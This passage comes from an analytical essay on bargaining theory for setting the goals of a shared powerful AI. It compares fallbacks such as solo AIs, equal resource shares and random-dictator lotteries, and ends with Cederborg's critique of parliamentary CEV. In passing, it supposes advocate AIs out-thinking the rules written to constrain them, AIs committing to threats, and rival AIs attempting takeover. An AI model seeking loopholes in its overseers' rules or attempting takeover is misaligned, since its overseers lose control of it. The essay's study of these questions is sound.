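| No loss of control, no conflict | 60, 40 | 60–40 |
| 30% risk of losing control | 42, 28 | 57–43 |
| Same risk, conflict costs each side 10 | 32, 18 | 57–43 |
| Same risk, conflict costs A 5 and B 25 | 37, 3 | 67–33 |

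A shared danger reduces A's advantage because A has more to lose. Conflict that hurts both principals equally does not change the deal, however severe it is, but conflict that hurts B more shifts the deal far in A's favor.

The principals also have to estimate these numbers, and each may be too confident. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 70 percent chance, they expect 80 and 70 points from a race without other risks. No division of 100 points can satisfy both. If they also believed that the race carried a 40 percent risk of losing control, their solo values would fall to 48 and 42, and a deal would be possible. In this example, they have to believe the risk is at least one third for a deal to be possible. Evidence that racing is dangerous can therefore lead two rivals to agree even if neither lowers its estimate of its own chances against the other.

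### Three ways to calculate it

Each principal's fallback is highest if we assume that it has the only powerful AI. A and B would then each get 100, but no outcome gives both of them everything, so no agreement could match both fallbacks. This assumption makes sense only for a principal so far ahead that nobody else could build a rival, and that principal has no selfish reason to share.

A more realistic way to calculate the fallback is to find an equilibrium, in which each principal builds the AI that serves it best, given what the others build. The result is a forecast of what would happen if the talks failed and each principal acted in its own interest.

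In Nash's 1953 threat game, the principals choose their fallback plans to get a better deal, as the upstream state does when it plans to flood its neighbor's fields. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, compares this game with the equilibrium. He studies agents who are too far apart to communicate and must work out a compromise by reasoning about one another. One of his examples has the payoffs below, with A's first. The names of the moves are added here.

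| | B helps A | B serves itself | B attacks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A helps B** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **A serves itself** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

In equilibrium, A and B each serve themselves and get 3 points. With that as the fallback, the Nash solution has them help each other and get 4 points each. In the threat game, B declares that it will attack if the talks fail. The attack would lower B's payoff by only 1 point from the equilibrium but A's by 6, so the fallback becomes (−3, 2). The Nash solution moves to (2.5, 4.75), which gives A less than the 3 points it would have got with no deal and no threat.

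Treutlein has two doubts about the threat game. First, the threat works only if A believes it, but B gains nothing by attacking once the talks have failed, and people often can't bind themselves to act against their later interests. Second, he thinks a rational agent should probably refuse to give in to coercion, so it shouldn't measure its gains from a fallback that consists of a threat. But calling something a threat already requires an idea of what would have happened otherwise, so this rule relies on another fallback.

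There is less reason to doubt that others will believe an AI's commitments than a person's. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AIs that credibly report both their demands and what each will do if those demands clash. Before the talks, an AI might bind itself by handing the decision to a successor trained to follow a fixed approach. It might also stop listening to the other AI for a while, to show that any commitment the other makes in the meantime can't influence it. If both AIs do this, they may commit to incompatible demands.

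With three or more principals, the equilibrium has another weakness, because some of them could build an AI together and leave the rest out. In another of Treutlein's examples, A, B and C would get 5, 5 and 15 if each acted alone, and an agreement could give them 6, 6 and 17. But A and B can get 8 each by working together, which leaves C with 5. No agreement gives A and B that much while keeping C at 15, so if the shared AI must guarantee C that equilibrium payoff, A and B will leave.

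Treutlein suggests a different fallback, the best each principal could secure if the others formed whatever groups suited them but made no threats. In this example, it lowers C's fallback from 15 to 5. An agreement worth 8, 8 and 5 to A, B and C then becomes acceptable, and no group could do better by leaving it. But with every fallback at 5, the Nash solution gives 7, 7 and 11, and A and B would still rather leave. The principals would need a different bargaining solution to reach the stable agreement.

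### The incentive to race

When solo AIs are the fallback, a principal can get a better deal by improving an AI it never intends to use. Under the straight-line formula, A gains half a unit in the deal for each unit added to A's solo value or taken from B's.

Suppose each principal can give up 4 points to make its solo AI 10 points better. If only one does this, it gains 5 points in the deal and comes out 1 ahead. If both do, the deal doesn't change and each is 4 points worse off. Neither can safely stop first, because it would lose 5 points instead of 4 if its rival continued.

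Since only the difference between dA and dB counts, A may also prefer an AI that is worse for A but does more harm to B. An AI worth 50 to A that leaves B with 40 gets A a deal worth 55, while one worth 45 to A that leaves B with 10 gets A a deal worth 67.5. Sabotaging B's computers would also help A by lowering dB.

The weaker side in a race has a different temptation, which is to make the race more dangerous for everyone, including itself. In the model above, raising the risk of losing control from 30 to 50 percent cuts A's share of the deal from 57 to 55 points, because A had more to lose, and B would gain those 2 points.

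If the frontier has a corner, some of these incentives can disappear, because solo values can change a lot without moving the Nash agreement. The incentives also change if solo AIs count only as outside options. Once A's solo AI is worth more to A than the deal on offer, A gains a full unit of value for each unit of improvement in that AI. This gives A a stronger incentive to build, but A no longer gains anything by harming B's AI.

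Critch warns that a principal may exaggerate its alternative to get a better deal. Exaggerating is easier than building a better AI, and a claim about an AI that a principal would build alone is hard to check. A state can photograph a dam from orbit, but it may know little about how far a rival's laboratory has got.

### Bargaining as if conflict were costly

Making the fallback less destructive can leave one principal with a worse deal, even if it improves the fallback for both. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 points, and a failed negotiation would lead to a war worth 30 to A and 0 to B. If each gets its fallback plus half of the remaining points, A gets 65 and B gets 35. If they agreed in advance to fight less destructively, so that the war was worth 40 to A and 25 to B, A would get 57.5 and B would get 42.5. A would lose 7.5 points by agreeing to the safer war, so it would probably refuse.

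A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 as a change to how parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the example, A and B would keep bargaining as if failure were worth 30 and 0, so the deal would stay at 65–35. If the talks failed anyway, they would get 40 and 25 instead, so both would gain.

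A simulated conflict is one way to do this. Two sides that would have gone to war over a territory instead hold a lottery for it, in which each side's chance of winning is the same as it would have been in the war. Another way is a surrogate goal, which is something new that a principal makes its AI care about so that others will threaten it instead of what the principal already values. For example, the downstream state could build its AI to protect a particular empty field slightly more than the state's crops. If the AI gives in to threats against the field exactly as often as it would to threats against the crops, the upstream state gets as much by threatening the field, and nobody goes hungry if it carries out the threat.

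The danger is that the parties will bargain harder once failure is less bad for them. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, explain how to limit this, summarizing a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni and others. In one example, two nations are dividing territory worth 100, and a war would do 50 worth of damage to each. The worst efficient agreement for either nation is one where it concedes the whole territory and gets 0. The nations can therefore replace the war with an outcome worth 0 to each. This doesn't reward stubbornness, because neither nation does better by failing to agree than by conceding everything.

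The result shows that each nation would choose this arrangement for itself, without having to agree on what a fair division is. But it assumes that the nations commit at the same time, that they can verify each other's commitments perfectly, and that neither expects the other to punish it for taking part. AIs that can read each other's code might come close to meeting these conditions, but two governments wouldn't. Macé and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't be any stronger under some beliefs that meet these assumptions, so the nations may still end up with 0 each when they could have shared 100.

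The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, applies the idea to a shared AI. A and B are negotiating over the values of a successor, and each will try to take over if they fail to agree. A demands half of the successor's values. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. A safe Pareto improvement keeps both demands but replaces the device with ordinary takeover attempts, which are far better for both sides but still a poor way to settle an AI's goals.

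The group assumes advanced AIs will probably use such arrangements by default, and its agenda focuses on how people or early AIs might accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group plans to test whether current models recommend commitments like this, to persuade AI companies to keep the option open, and to prepare for AIs to do some of the research.

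It is not settled what a party must promise before others will join. One candidate is that party A makes the same demands whether or not party B takes part. A stricter one is that these demands also match what A would have demanded if it had known from the start that B wouldn't take part. A could pass the first test but fail the second by demanding 60 percent from everyone when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had expected a real war.

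Safe Pareto improvements are designed to leave bargaining power unchanged. That makes them easier for a strong principal to accept, but the deal in the example remains 65–35, and each side still gains half a unit for every unit it adds to its solo AI. They reduce the damage from failed talks, but not the incentive to race to improve solo AIs beforehand.

### If a joint national project breaks down

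When two states build an AI together, what each could achieve with an AI of its own changes during the project. Each learns from the other, and one may end up with most of the equipment on its territory. If they reopen talks halfway through, the fallback is whatever each could do with its part of the unfinished project. The founding treaty can settle much of this in advance by specifying who gets the model and the computers if the project ends early.

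Suppose the finished AI would be worth 100 points and A hosts the project. With illustrative numbers for what each state could do after a breakdown, three possible clauses lead to very different deals:

| If the project ends early | Fallback (A, B) | Deal (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Each state takes a copy of the model | 45, 35 | 55–45 |
| The host keeps everything | 80, 5 | 87.5–12.5 |
| Both states delete the model | 25, 20 | 52.5–47.5 |

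When the states argue about where to put the data center, they are thus partly arguing about the AI's goals. If the treaty has no clause covering what happens to the AI when the deal ends, the host will probably keep everything. Deleting the AI gives the most even result here, but B would have to be sure that A had kept no copy, and neither state can delete what its engineers have learned. Giving each state a copy is easier to promise, but it would leave two rivals with powerful AIs and a new reason to quarrel.

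### Durable deals and unequal ones

The best argument for this fallback is that with it, principals who could leave and build their own AI gain by signing the agreement. A plan that ignores what the strongest principals could get alone depends on their generosity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so, because developers answer to investors and governments.

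But this leaves weaker parties with less. Suppose A's solo AI is worth 68 and B is a small state whose solo AI is worth 2. The deal splits the value 83–17. B does better than it would alone, but it gets so little only because A has more chips and engineers, and perhaps because A could threaten it. The philosopher David Gauthier would exclude anything a party gained by force from its fallback. People with no AI of their own and no state to bargain for them would be even worse off.

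The participation constraint also doesn't require giving A 83, since A will stay in the deal for anything above its solo value of 68. If the two would otherwise split the total evenly, the shared AI could treat 68 as A's minimum and settle at about 68–32, which nearly doubles B's share from 17.

A deal that only just satisfies A is fragile. If A's engineers make a breakthrough that raises its solo value to 75, A will leave a deal worth 68 but not one worth 83. The margin between the deal's value and A's solo value matters most while the principals are still building the shared AI. Once the shared AI is running and is far stronger than anything A could build alone, A may no longer be able to leave.

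## Equal shares of resources

With solo AIs as the fallback, a principal does better if it has more chips and engineers than the others. An equal-shares fallback ignores such advantages. The designer lists the resources a powerful AI could put to use, such as land, energy, computing power and material in space, and assumes that every principal gets an equal part if the talks fail. The calculation has three steps:

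1. For each principal, an AI plans the best use of that principal's share, given what the other owners would do with theirs.
2. The utilities that result from these plans become the fallback.
3. The principals trade parts of their shares, pool them or agree on a joint plan, and none of them accepts less than its fallback.

The planning AIs have to be equally capable, because otherwise the owner of the best one would get more from the same share. A designer can assume equal capability, since the fallback is stipulated and nobody has to carry out the division.

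The designer also has to decide what to divide. Dividing everything would include people's houses and savings. A milder version divides only what nobody owns yet, such as resources in space. If A owns 8 units today, B owns 2 and another 990 are unclaimed, splitting the unclaimed units equally leaves A with 503 and B with 497. Leaving existing property alone therefore barely changes the shares if the AI makes far more available than anyone owns now.

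### Auctions and envy

In 1981 the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide an uninhabited island equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for land, animals or fruit trees. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody prefers another survivor's bundle to their own.

Dworkin thought a division could be unfair even if nobody envied anyone else's share. If someone traded everything on the island for fine wine and rare eggs and divided them equally, there would be no envy, but a survivor who disliked both would have good reason to complain. In the auction, that survivor can bid for something else.

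Economists call the formal version competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Everyone has the same budget, and prices settle where demand equals supply. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, because they could have afforded it but preferred their own.

Suppose the two states on the river are dividing its water. The upstream state values the whole winter flow at 40 points and the summer flow at 60, while the downstream state values them at 10 and 90. Half of each flow is worth 50 points to either state. If each state has 100 tokens, the winter flow sells for 80 tokens and the summer flow for 120. The upstream state buys all the winter water and a sixth of the summer water, and the downstream state buys the rest. The upstream state ends up with 50 points and the downstream state with 75.

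The upstream state gains nothing over an even split, because the prices match its own valuations of the two flows. In a bargain it could refuse such a trade. The Nash solution with the even split as the fallback gives the upstream state about 58 points and the downstream state 62.5. So an auction with equal budgets is a different proposal from a bargain with equal shares as the fallback, and the downstream state should prefer the auction.

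An auction works best with many bidders, because with only two, each would notice that its own bids move the prices. But with three or more principals, the Nash solution can leave one envying another's bundle, even if each values its own bundle more than an equal share.

### Shares for moral theories

Philosophers have developed a closely related fallback for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines that the person assigns each theory an agent, which gets a share of the person's money and time equal to the person's confidence in that theory. Agents whose aims don't affect each other spend their shares as they like, but agents whose aims conflict may do better by trading.

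Kaczmarek and colleagues turn this into a formal bargain. In one of their examples, Jane is giving away her savings and is equally torn between two theories. One favors creating more happy people, and the other holds that creating anyone is wrong. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions she gives to each, the two theories value her donations at

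10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each agent spends its half on its own favorite, the effects cancel and both theories rate the result at 0. Neither agent would switch to malaria nets alone, because that would lower its result from 0 to −3.5. If both switch, each gets 3. With the even split as the fallback, the Nash solution is to spend everything on nets.

Unequal shares make such deals smaller. If Jane's numbers are counted in pounds, an agent with £1,000 and one with £1 could each move £1 to malaria nets and be 6 points better off. Plant suggests that the richer agent might refuse to compromise and would rather let the other slightly counteract its spending. That is true if the only deal on offer commits all the money.

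Shares also limit the influence of extreme views. Plant considers a religion that values saving one soul vastly more than saving a life. If Jane averaged her theories, even slight confidence in this religion could determine all her giving. With proportional shares, the religion gets a tiny part of the money. Similarly, a fanatic among the principals of a shared AI gets one share, however strongly they feel.

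The main objection is that this approach assumes the division instead of deriving it. A theory of moral uncertainty should arguably explain how much of Jane's money each view deserves. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use her confidence to weight the Nash product, so the bargain determines how her money is divided, and the, shares needn't match her confidence. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend their starting point by comparing it to a market in which everyone has a fair share of property. This comparison explains why an owner may turn down a trade, but not what makes the original shares fair.

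Equal shares among people have the same gap. The best argument for them is that nobody made the unclaimed resources, so nobody has a better claim than anyone else. This is fairly convincing for a distant galaxy but less so for a data center that somebody paid for and built.

### Per person or per state

Giving each state an equal share would leave people with very unequal shares. India has about 1.4 billion inhabitants and Tuvalu about 10,000, so a Tuvaluan would have roughly 140,000 times as much as an Indian. A state could also get a second share by splitting in two.

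Dividing resources per person avoids this, but the bargaining solution may bring back some of the inequality. Suppose a large state has 90 million people and a small one 10 million. Their separate shares are worth 60 points in total, and a joint plan would be worth 100.

| Fallback | How they divide the gains | Deal (large–small) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per state (30, 30) | Equally | 50–50 |
| Equal per person (54, 6) | Equally | 74–26 |
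| Equal per person (54, 6) | By population | 90–10 |

In the second row, each citizen of the small state still gets about three times as much as each citizen of the large one. To treat people equally, the designer has to count them in the bargaining solution as well as in the fallback.

Allocating shares by population would create disputes over the count, since states that could lose resources would have a reason to resist an accurate census. Similarly, Plant notes that when confidence determines the shares, an agent may oppose further study of ethics because it could lose resources. A state that receives a share for each citizen may also spend it on things its citizens don't want, but giving the shares directly to citizens would remove much of the government's reason to sign the agreement.

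### People who don't exist yet

Any plan for equal shares raises the question of what limits there would be on creating descendants. A reader of *everything is okay*, a short story about a utopia, thought this was the most important question the story left open. Suppose A and B each have 50 units and A creates eight children. If everyone can claim an equal share, each of the ten people gets 10 units, so A's family has 90 and B has 10. Someone who could copy their own mind on a computer might be able to create that many descendants quickly.

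If the children's shares come out of A's instead, B keeps 50, but A and the children have only about 5.6 each. The children did nothing to deserve less than B. The designer could require parents to give each new person at least 5 units, which would limit A to nine children. This would prevent the worst poverty but not the inequality. When resources are fixed, no rule can keep everyone's share equal and also stop A's decisions from shrinking B's.

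A fallback that counts only people alive on a certain date is simpler, and since nobody has to live under it, the agreement itself can provide for people born later. But the people who set that date have a stake in which date is chosen. Yampolskiy (2019) notes that some writers would count future and potential people, as well as animals and other sentient beings. If animals have shares, somebody has to decide what they want and bargain for them.

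### Things nobody can divide

States cannot divide the climate between them. If a cold state uses its share of resources to warm the planet and a hot state uses its share to cool it, both may spend heavily and change nothing, like Jane's two agents.

Splitting a resource can be worse than leaving it unused. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flood that has trapped ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Using all the bricks to block one shaft would save the animals in it and drown the rest. If two rescuers disagree and each uses half the bricks on a different shaft, the debris kills every animal, whereas doing nothing would save six giraffes and twelve canaries. If this split is the fallback, guaranteeing that nobody does worse than the fallback offers no protection, because every animal dies in it.

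The value of a share also depends on what its owner may do with it. Suppose two states on a river have equal shares, worth 40 points to each if neither pollutes. By polluting, the upstream state could raise its own value to 50 and lower its neighbor's to 10. A deal to keep the river clean is worth 80 points in total. The straight-line formula divides them 60–20 in the upstream state's favor if the fallback allows pollution, and 40–40 if it forbids it. The upstream state therefore gains 20 points from the right to pollute, even though the shares are equal in both cases.

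The same difficulty is worse for a ban that everyone must obey. If ninety-nine owners out of a hundred obey a ban on building plagues and the other owner builds one, the ninety-nine get far less than 99 percent of the ban's benefit. The ban has to be part of the fallback, so the principals have to settle some of the most important rules before they start bargaining.

Equal shares favor people whose wishes don't depend on anyone else, because a shared culture may disappear when people take their shares and go their own way. Suppose a hermit and an opera singer can divide 100 points if they cooperate. Alone, the hermit gets 45 points from an equal share of resources, while the singer gets only 10 because opera needs an orchestra and an audience. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, the hermit ends up with 67.5 points and the singer with 32.5.

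Even when people can divide their resources, they may all gain by pooling them. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes 10 billion people with $10,000 each. They can buy basic goods, private luxuries such as simulations of themselves, or a common good that everyone values slightly, such as new civilizations full of happy people. Each person values a dollar spent on private luxuries 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the common good.

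Without coordination, each person spends $400 of their $10,000 on basics and the rest on luxuries. With coordination, each spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the common good, which raises everyone's utility from 260 to 505 by the essay's formula. Someone who kept buying luxuries while everyone else funded the common good would get about 755, so people have a strong reason not to contribute. Forethought thinks it is surprisingly hard to solve this problem with voluntary contracts. A bargain that required everyone's consent would solve it in principle, because a single refusal would return everyone to 260, but it would also let one stubborn person block the plan for 10 billion people.

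If 200 rulers with the same preferences owned everything instead, they wouldn't fund the common good at all, because pooling would multiply each ruler's dollar by only 200. This is a reason to divide resources per person, but it depends heavily on the assumed preferences. Forethought notes that people who always spend a fixed fraction of their money on each type of good would not contribute more just because others did.

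Principals can also settle indivisible matters together and trade across them. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jenny, who faces two yes-or-no decisions. Each of her two moral theories gives great weight to a different decision and little to the other. The Nash solution is a coin toss for each decision if she handles them separately, but if she handles them together, she follows each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight. A state could similarly accept a ban it mildly dislikes in return for control of a dam.

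### Expensive tastes

Equal resources don't bring equal satisfaction. Suppose A and B each have 50 units. A wants a cottage and a garden, which take 10 units. B wants enormous telescopes and values every additional unit as much as the last. *Stratified Utopia*, a forum essay about dividing the universe among different values, similarly distinguishes "mundane" values, which human-scale amounts of resources can satisfy, from "exotic" values, whose satisfaction grows in proportion to resources.

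With equal shares, A has everything it wants and B has half of what it could use. Dworkin argued that people should not get more resources because their tastes require more, since whatever B uses is unavailable to others. That seems right if B wants telescopes, but less so if B needs 60 units of medical treatment to live as well as A does on 10. For disabilities, Dworkin proposed compensating people according to the insurance they would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk. The designer would then have to decide which wants are tastes and which are needs, and people would disagree about cases such as religious duties that require a lot of resources.

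A also has 40 units left over. A would lose nothing by giving them to B, so equal shares are easy to improve on. But if A dislikes B, A can also use them to make B's life worse without losing anything.

### ELYSIUM and hostile owners

One reader of *Stratified Utopia* points out that some people's utopias are net negative for each other. This is a serious problem for *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024), a forum post that proposes giving every human a separate utopia. An AI advocate would represent each person, and people who wanted to live together could pool their resources. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon, and any new mind would have to consent enthusiastically to its creation. Another reader thought an aligned superintelligence might impose equal computing budgets.

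Cederborg objected that the advocates would include many clever AIs with reasons to hurt other people. In his example, the advocate of a fanatic called Bob would want to punish a heretic called Steve, and could design a mind that Steve regards as a version of himself. This mind would consent because it believes it has a duty to exist, and its own thoughts would make it suffer terribly without anyone torturing it. Closing this loophole wouldn't be enough, because an AI cleverer than the people who wrote the rules would probably find another.

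Roko suggested letting people block a computation they object to by giving up as many resources as the computation uses. Both amounts would then be destroyed, so both sides would have reason to negotiate. But people with modest wants lose very little by giving up resources. With equal shares, ten of them could each give up 90 percent of their resources and destroy all the resources of nine neighbors. A majority with 55 percent of all resources could give up 45 points of that to destroy the minority's 45 percent, and still have 10 percent left.

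Roko replied that the rules should forbid threats made to extract resources. Cederborg answered that the majority might act because it wanted to, without threatening anyone. Roko also proposed a block that would remove Bob's memories of Steve. Cederborg thought Bob's advocate would still search for heretics, and that erasing every trace of a person would damage many other memories. He would rather let each person influence which preferences other people's AIs adopt about that person.

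These objections are strongest if people would actually live with equal shares. When equal shares are only a fallback, the designer can calculate each share's value as if its owner had no wishes about other people, much as the first stage of Kosoy's bargain does. Counting hostile wishes would reward people for having them, just as a fallback based on threats rewards people for making threats.

### Who gains

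Equal shares most clearly benefit people who own little now and cannot build a powerful AI. Suppose A has 80 percent of the wealth and 95 percent of the power to seize resources in a conflict. Suppose also that the fallback is worth 60 points in total and the agreement is worth 100.

| Basis for the fallback | Fallback (A, B) | Deal (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Present wealth | 48, 12 | 68–32 |
| Present power | 57, 3 | 77–23 |
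| Equal shares | 30, 30 | 50–50 |

B's part of the deal is more than 1.5 times as large under equal shares as under present wealth, and more than twice as large as under present power. The populations of large, poor countries gain most if each person gets one share, while the smallest countries gain most if each state gets one.

Among people with equal shares, those who can do a lot on their own have an advantage over those who need company or a common culture. If the resources are auctioned, people with unusual tastes also have an advantage, because the things they want sell for less.

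Equal shares give the strongest principals little reason to join. A state that could get 70 points from a solo AI would turn down the 50 in the table unless the designer guaranteed it at least 70. Without such a guarantee, this fallback is practical mainly when the principals are about equally strong or whoever controls the AI is willing to give up an advantage.

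## An equal chance of sole control

A designer can set the fallback by imagining a lottery that gives one principal the whole AI, instead of dividing the resources. With *n* principals, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, and each principal's fallback is the average of what they would get under each possible winner. Economists call this rule random dictator. Nobody has to hold the lottery, because it only sets the fallbacks from which the principals bargain.

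In the river example, an equal chance of sole control is an even lottery between Power and Harvest, worth 0.5 to each state. Each party's average includes the cases where it loses, and the value of those cases depends entirely on what the winner would do to it. The states on the river would only ignore each other's wishes, but some winners would treat the losers much worse.

### The moral parliament

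The lottery came into AI alignment from moral philosophy. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) asked how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. His answer, developed with Toby Ord, is an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote.

In an ordinary vote, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Unknown to them, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so the person never has to choose at random.

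Suppose 60 delegates hold the upstream state's view of the river and 40 hold the downstream state's. If they knew that the goal with the most votes would win, the 60 would vote for Power. If they expect a lottery, voting for their favorites is worth 0.6 to the upstream delegates and 0.4 to the downstream ones. The mixed goal is worth 0.7 to both groups, so all 100 vote for it.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out the idea in more detail. In its example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Only 30 of her 100 delegates consider the curry permissible, but none of them strongly objects to it, so they would probably settle on it. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because the delegates bargain before they vote, so a delegate may vote for a compromise instead of their own side's favorite. If the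 delegates fail to strike a deal, they expect a random dictator, so that is their fallback.

Newberry and Ord also argue that the parliament resists fanaticism, since a theory gets no extra delegates for implying that the stakes are enormous. That is true, but a theory can still gain influence if the other theories' delegates dread what its delegates would do.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

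Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very advanced AI. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky describes it roughly as doing what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider every argument and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

Yudkowsky turns to Bostrom's parliament for cases where they would still disagree. He wants a small group that cares a lot about one question to be able to concentrate its influence on that question. For example, if a few people strongly oppose cruelty to animals and most people don't care much, the few should be able to prevent the cruelty without taking control of the AI.

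In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) traces this use of the parliament to a 2016 web page. This version replaces Bostrom's delegates, who represented theories in one person's head, with delegates who represent billions of people. davidad, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposed something similar in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He would let everyone with a stake in a powerful AI submit their own specifications, then search for the Nash solution with the random dictator as the fallback.

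### When the lottery equals equal shares

An equal chance of getting all the resources can be worth the same to a party as an equal share of them. Suppose n parties bargain over R units of resources, and A gets k points from each unit it owns. An equal share is worth kR/n to A. The lottery gives A a 1/n chance of kR points, so its expected value is also kR/n. This is why both fallbacks are (50, 50) in the two-resource example and lead to the same agreement.

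The equality holds only if each extra unit is worth as much as the last and A doesn't care what the others do with theirs. Even then, some people may not accept it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a donor, James, who can't decide between a charity for poor people and one for animals. If every pound is worth the same under each of his moral theories, then under the Nash solution dividing his money is exactly as good as tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it. They doubt that most people drawn to dividing the money would be just as happy with the coin.

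The equality doesn't hold under diminishing returns. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. B gets one point per unit, and A gets points equal to ten times the square root of its units, so either would get 100 points from having everything.

| Fallback | Value to A and B | Units in the Nash agreement (A–B) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 70.7, 50 | 50–50 |
| Lottery for everything | 50, 50 | 37–63 |

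Half the units give A more than two thirds of the value it would get from having them all, so A would much rather keep half than take an equal chance of getting everything or nothing. B is indifferent between half the units and that lottery. Because A gives up 13 units to avoid the lottery, principals with modest wants should prefer equal shares as the fallback.

The lottery does better than splitting a resource when half of the resource is worth much less than half as much as all of it. In the example of the flooded mineshafts, splitting the bricks kills every animal, but a lottery for all the bricks would save the animals in one shaft.

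Hostility matters under this lottery because nobody can resist a sole controller. With equal shares, people can use their own shares to protect themselves, and the rules can forbid attacks on them. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each values a unit at one point. A slightly dislikes B and, with sole control, would make B's life worth −60 points. B's fallback under the lottery is (100 − 60) / 2 = 20, while A's is about 50. The straight-line formula then gives A 65 and B 35. With secure equal shares, they would get 50 each.

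A hardly has to enjoy hurting B to gain these 15 points. What counts is how much B would suffer.

### Cederborg's argument

Cederborg's thought experiment applies this to the parliamentary version of CEV. It assumes that every delegate represents one person perfectly, so the problem can't come from an AI that misreads people. The delegates vote once, on which successor AI to build, because voting on each question separately can lead to cycles.

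1. A tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise.
2. Their delegates expect a lottery, so they think that even a few votes for this maximum punishment give it some chance of happening.
3. The fanatics would give up that small chance in return for a large chance of a lesser punishment.
4. The heretics' delegates also expect a lottery. They would rather accept the lesser punishment than run a small risk of the maximum one.
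5. Most delegates on both sides therefore vote for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

The lesser punishment can be severe, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's illustration, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures them for 10¹⁵ years.

Bostrom's device for avoiding the gamble makes the result especially perverse. The heretics accept punishment to escape a lottery that was never going to take place. The parliament chooses the option with the most votes, so they would have won easily if they had all voted for the outcome they wanted.

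A reviewer of the post thought that a smaller example with five people, cake and spanking would have been clearer. Suppose four of them would share the cake, which is worth 1 point to each person. The fifth is a sadist who would throw it away and give each of the others ten spankings, at a cost of 1 point per spanking. In a lottery for control, the four expect

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2.

They would do better to accept two spankings each followed by cake, which is worth −1. The sadist would accept too, because this gives the same average number of spankings as the lottery and guarantees the cake.

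### How much a hostile minority can demand

Yudkowsky accepted the objection and added a note to his description of CEV in 2023. He supposes that 1 percent of people would create hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, hell is worth −100 and an empty future is worth 0, the other 99 percent expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

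They would rather give the 1 percent the entire future, as long as nobody is hurt, because getting nothing is worth 0 to them. Yudkowsky thinks this is more than enough reason not to use the random dictator as the starting point. He adds that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that any of the 99 percent would share heaven with everyone if they won. If each would instead keep the future for themselves, an ordinary person would expect to gain almost nothing from a friendly winner and still expect to lose 1 point from the chance of a hostile one.

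In general, if a fraction *p* of people are hostile, the others would surrender everything when hell is more than (1 − *p*) / *p* times as bad as heaven is good. This threshold is 4 if one person in five is hostile, 99 if one in a hundred is, and about a million if one in a million is. The argument is weaker when hostile people are very rare, unless people's dread of suffering has no upper limit. Many people seem to accept tiny risks of terrible outcomes for modest benefits, such as by driving to a party.

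A bargaining solution may also take less from the others than the most they would surrender. Suppose the 1 percent value owning the whole future as much as they value hell for everyone else, and place no value on the others' heaven. Their fallback is then only 0.01, and the population-weighted Nash solution gives them 2 percent of the future instead of all of it.

The Nash solution offers much less protection as the worst punishment gets worse. Suppose the 1 percent value the maximum punishment at 1, a lesser one at 0.5 and heaven for the heretics at 0. Everyone else values heaven at 1 and the lesser punishment at −10.

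| Value of the maximum punishment to the 99 percent | What they expect from the lottery | Chance of the lesser punishment in the Nash agreement |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | −0.01 | 2% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 3% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | 11% |
| −100,000 | −999.01 | 93% |

Once the maximum punishment is worse than about −108,000, the agreement makes the lesser punishment certain. The difference between heaven and the lesser punishment is then trivial compared with what the 99 percent expect from the lottery, so the formula gives that loss almost no weight.

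Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already found that a moral theory with only 1 percent of a person's confidence can win outright under the Nash solution. This happens when the fallback is far worse for the majority theory than either available option, but not much worse for the minority theory. They weren't sure whether real cases would meet this condition. A case where some people want heretics to suffer, and an AI could make heretics suffer without limit, would easily meet it.

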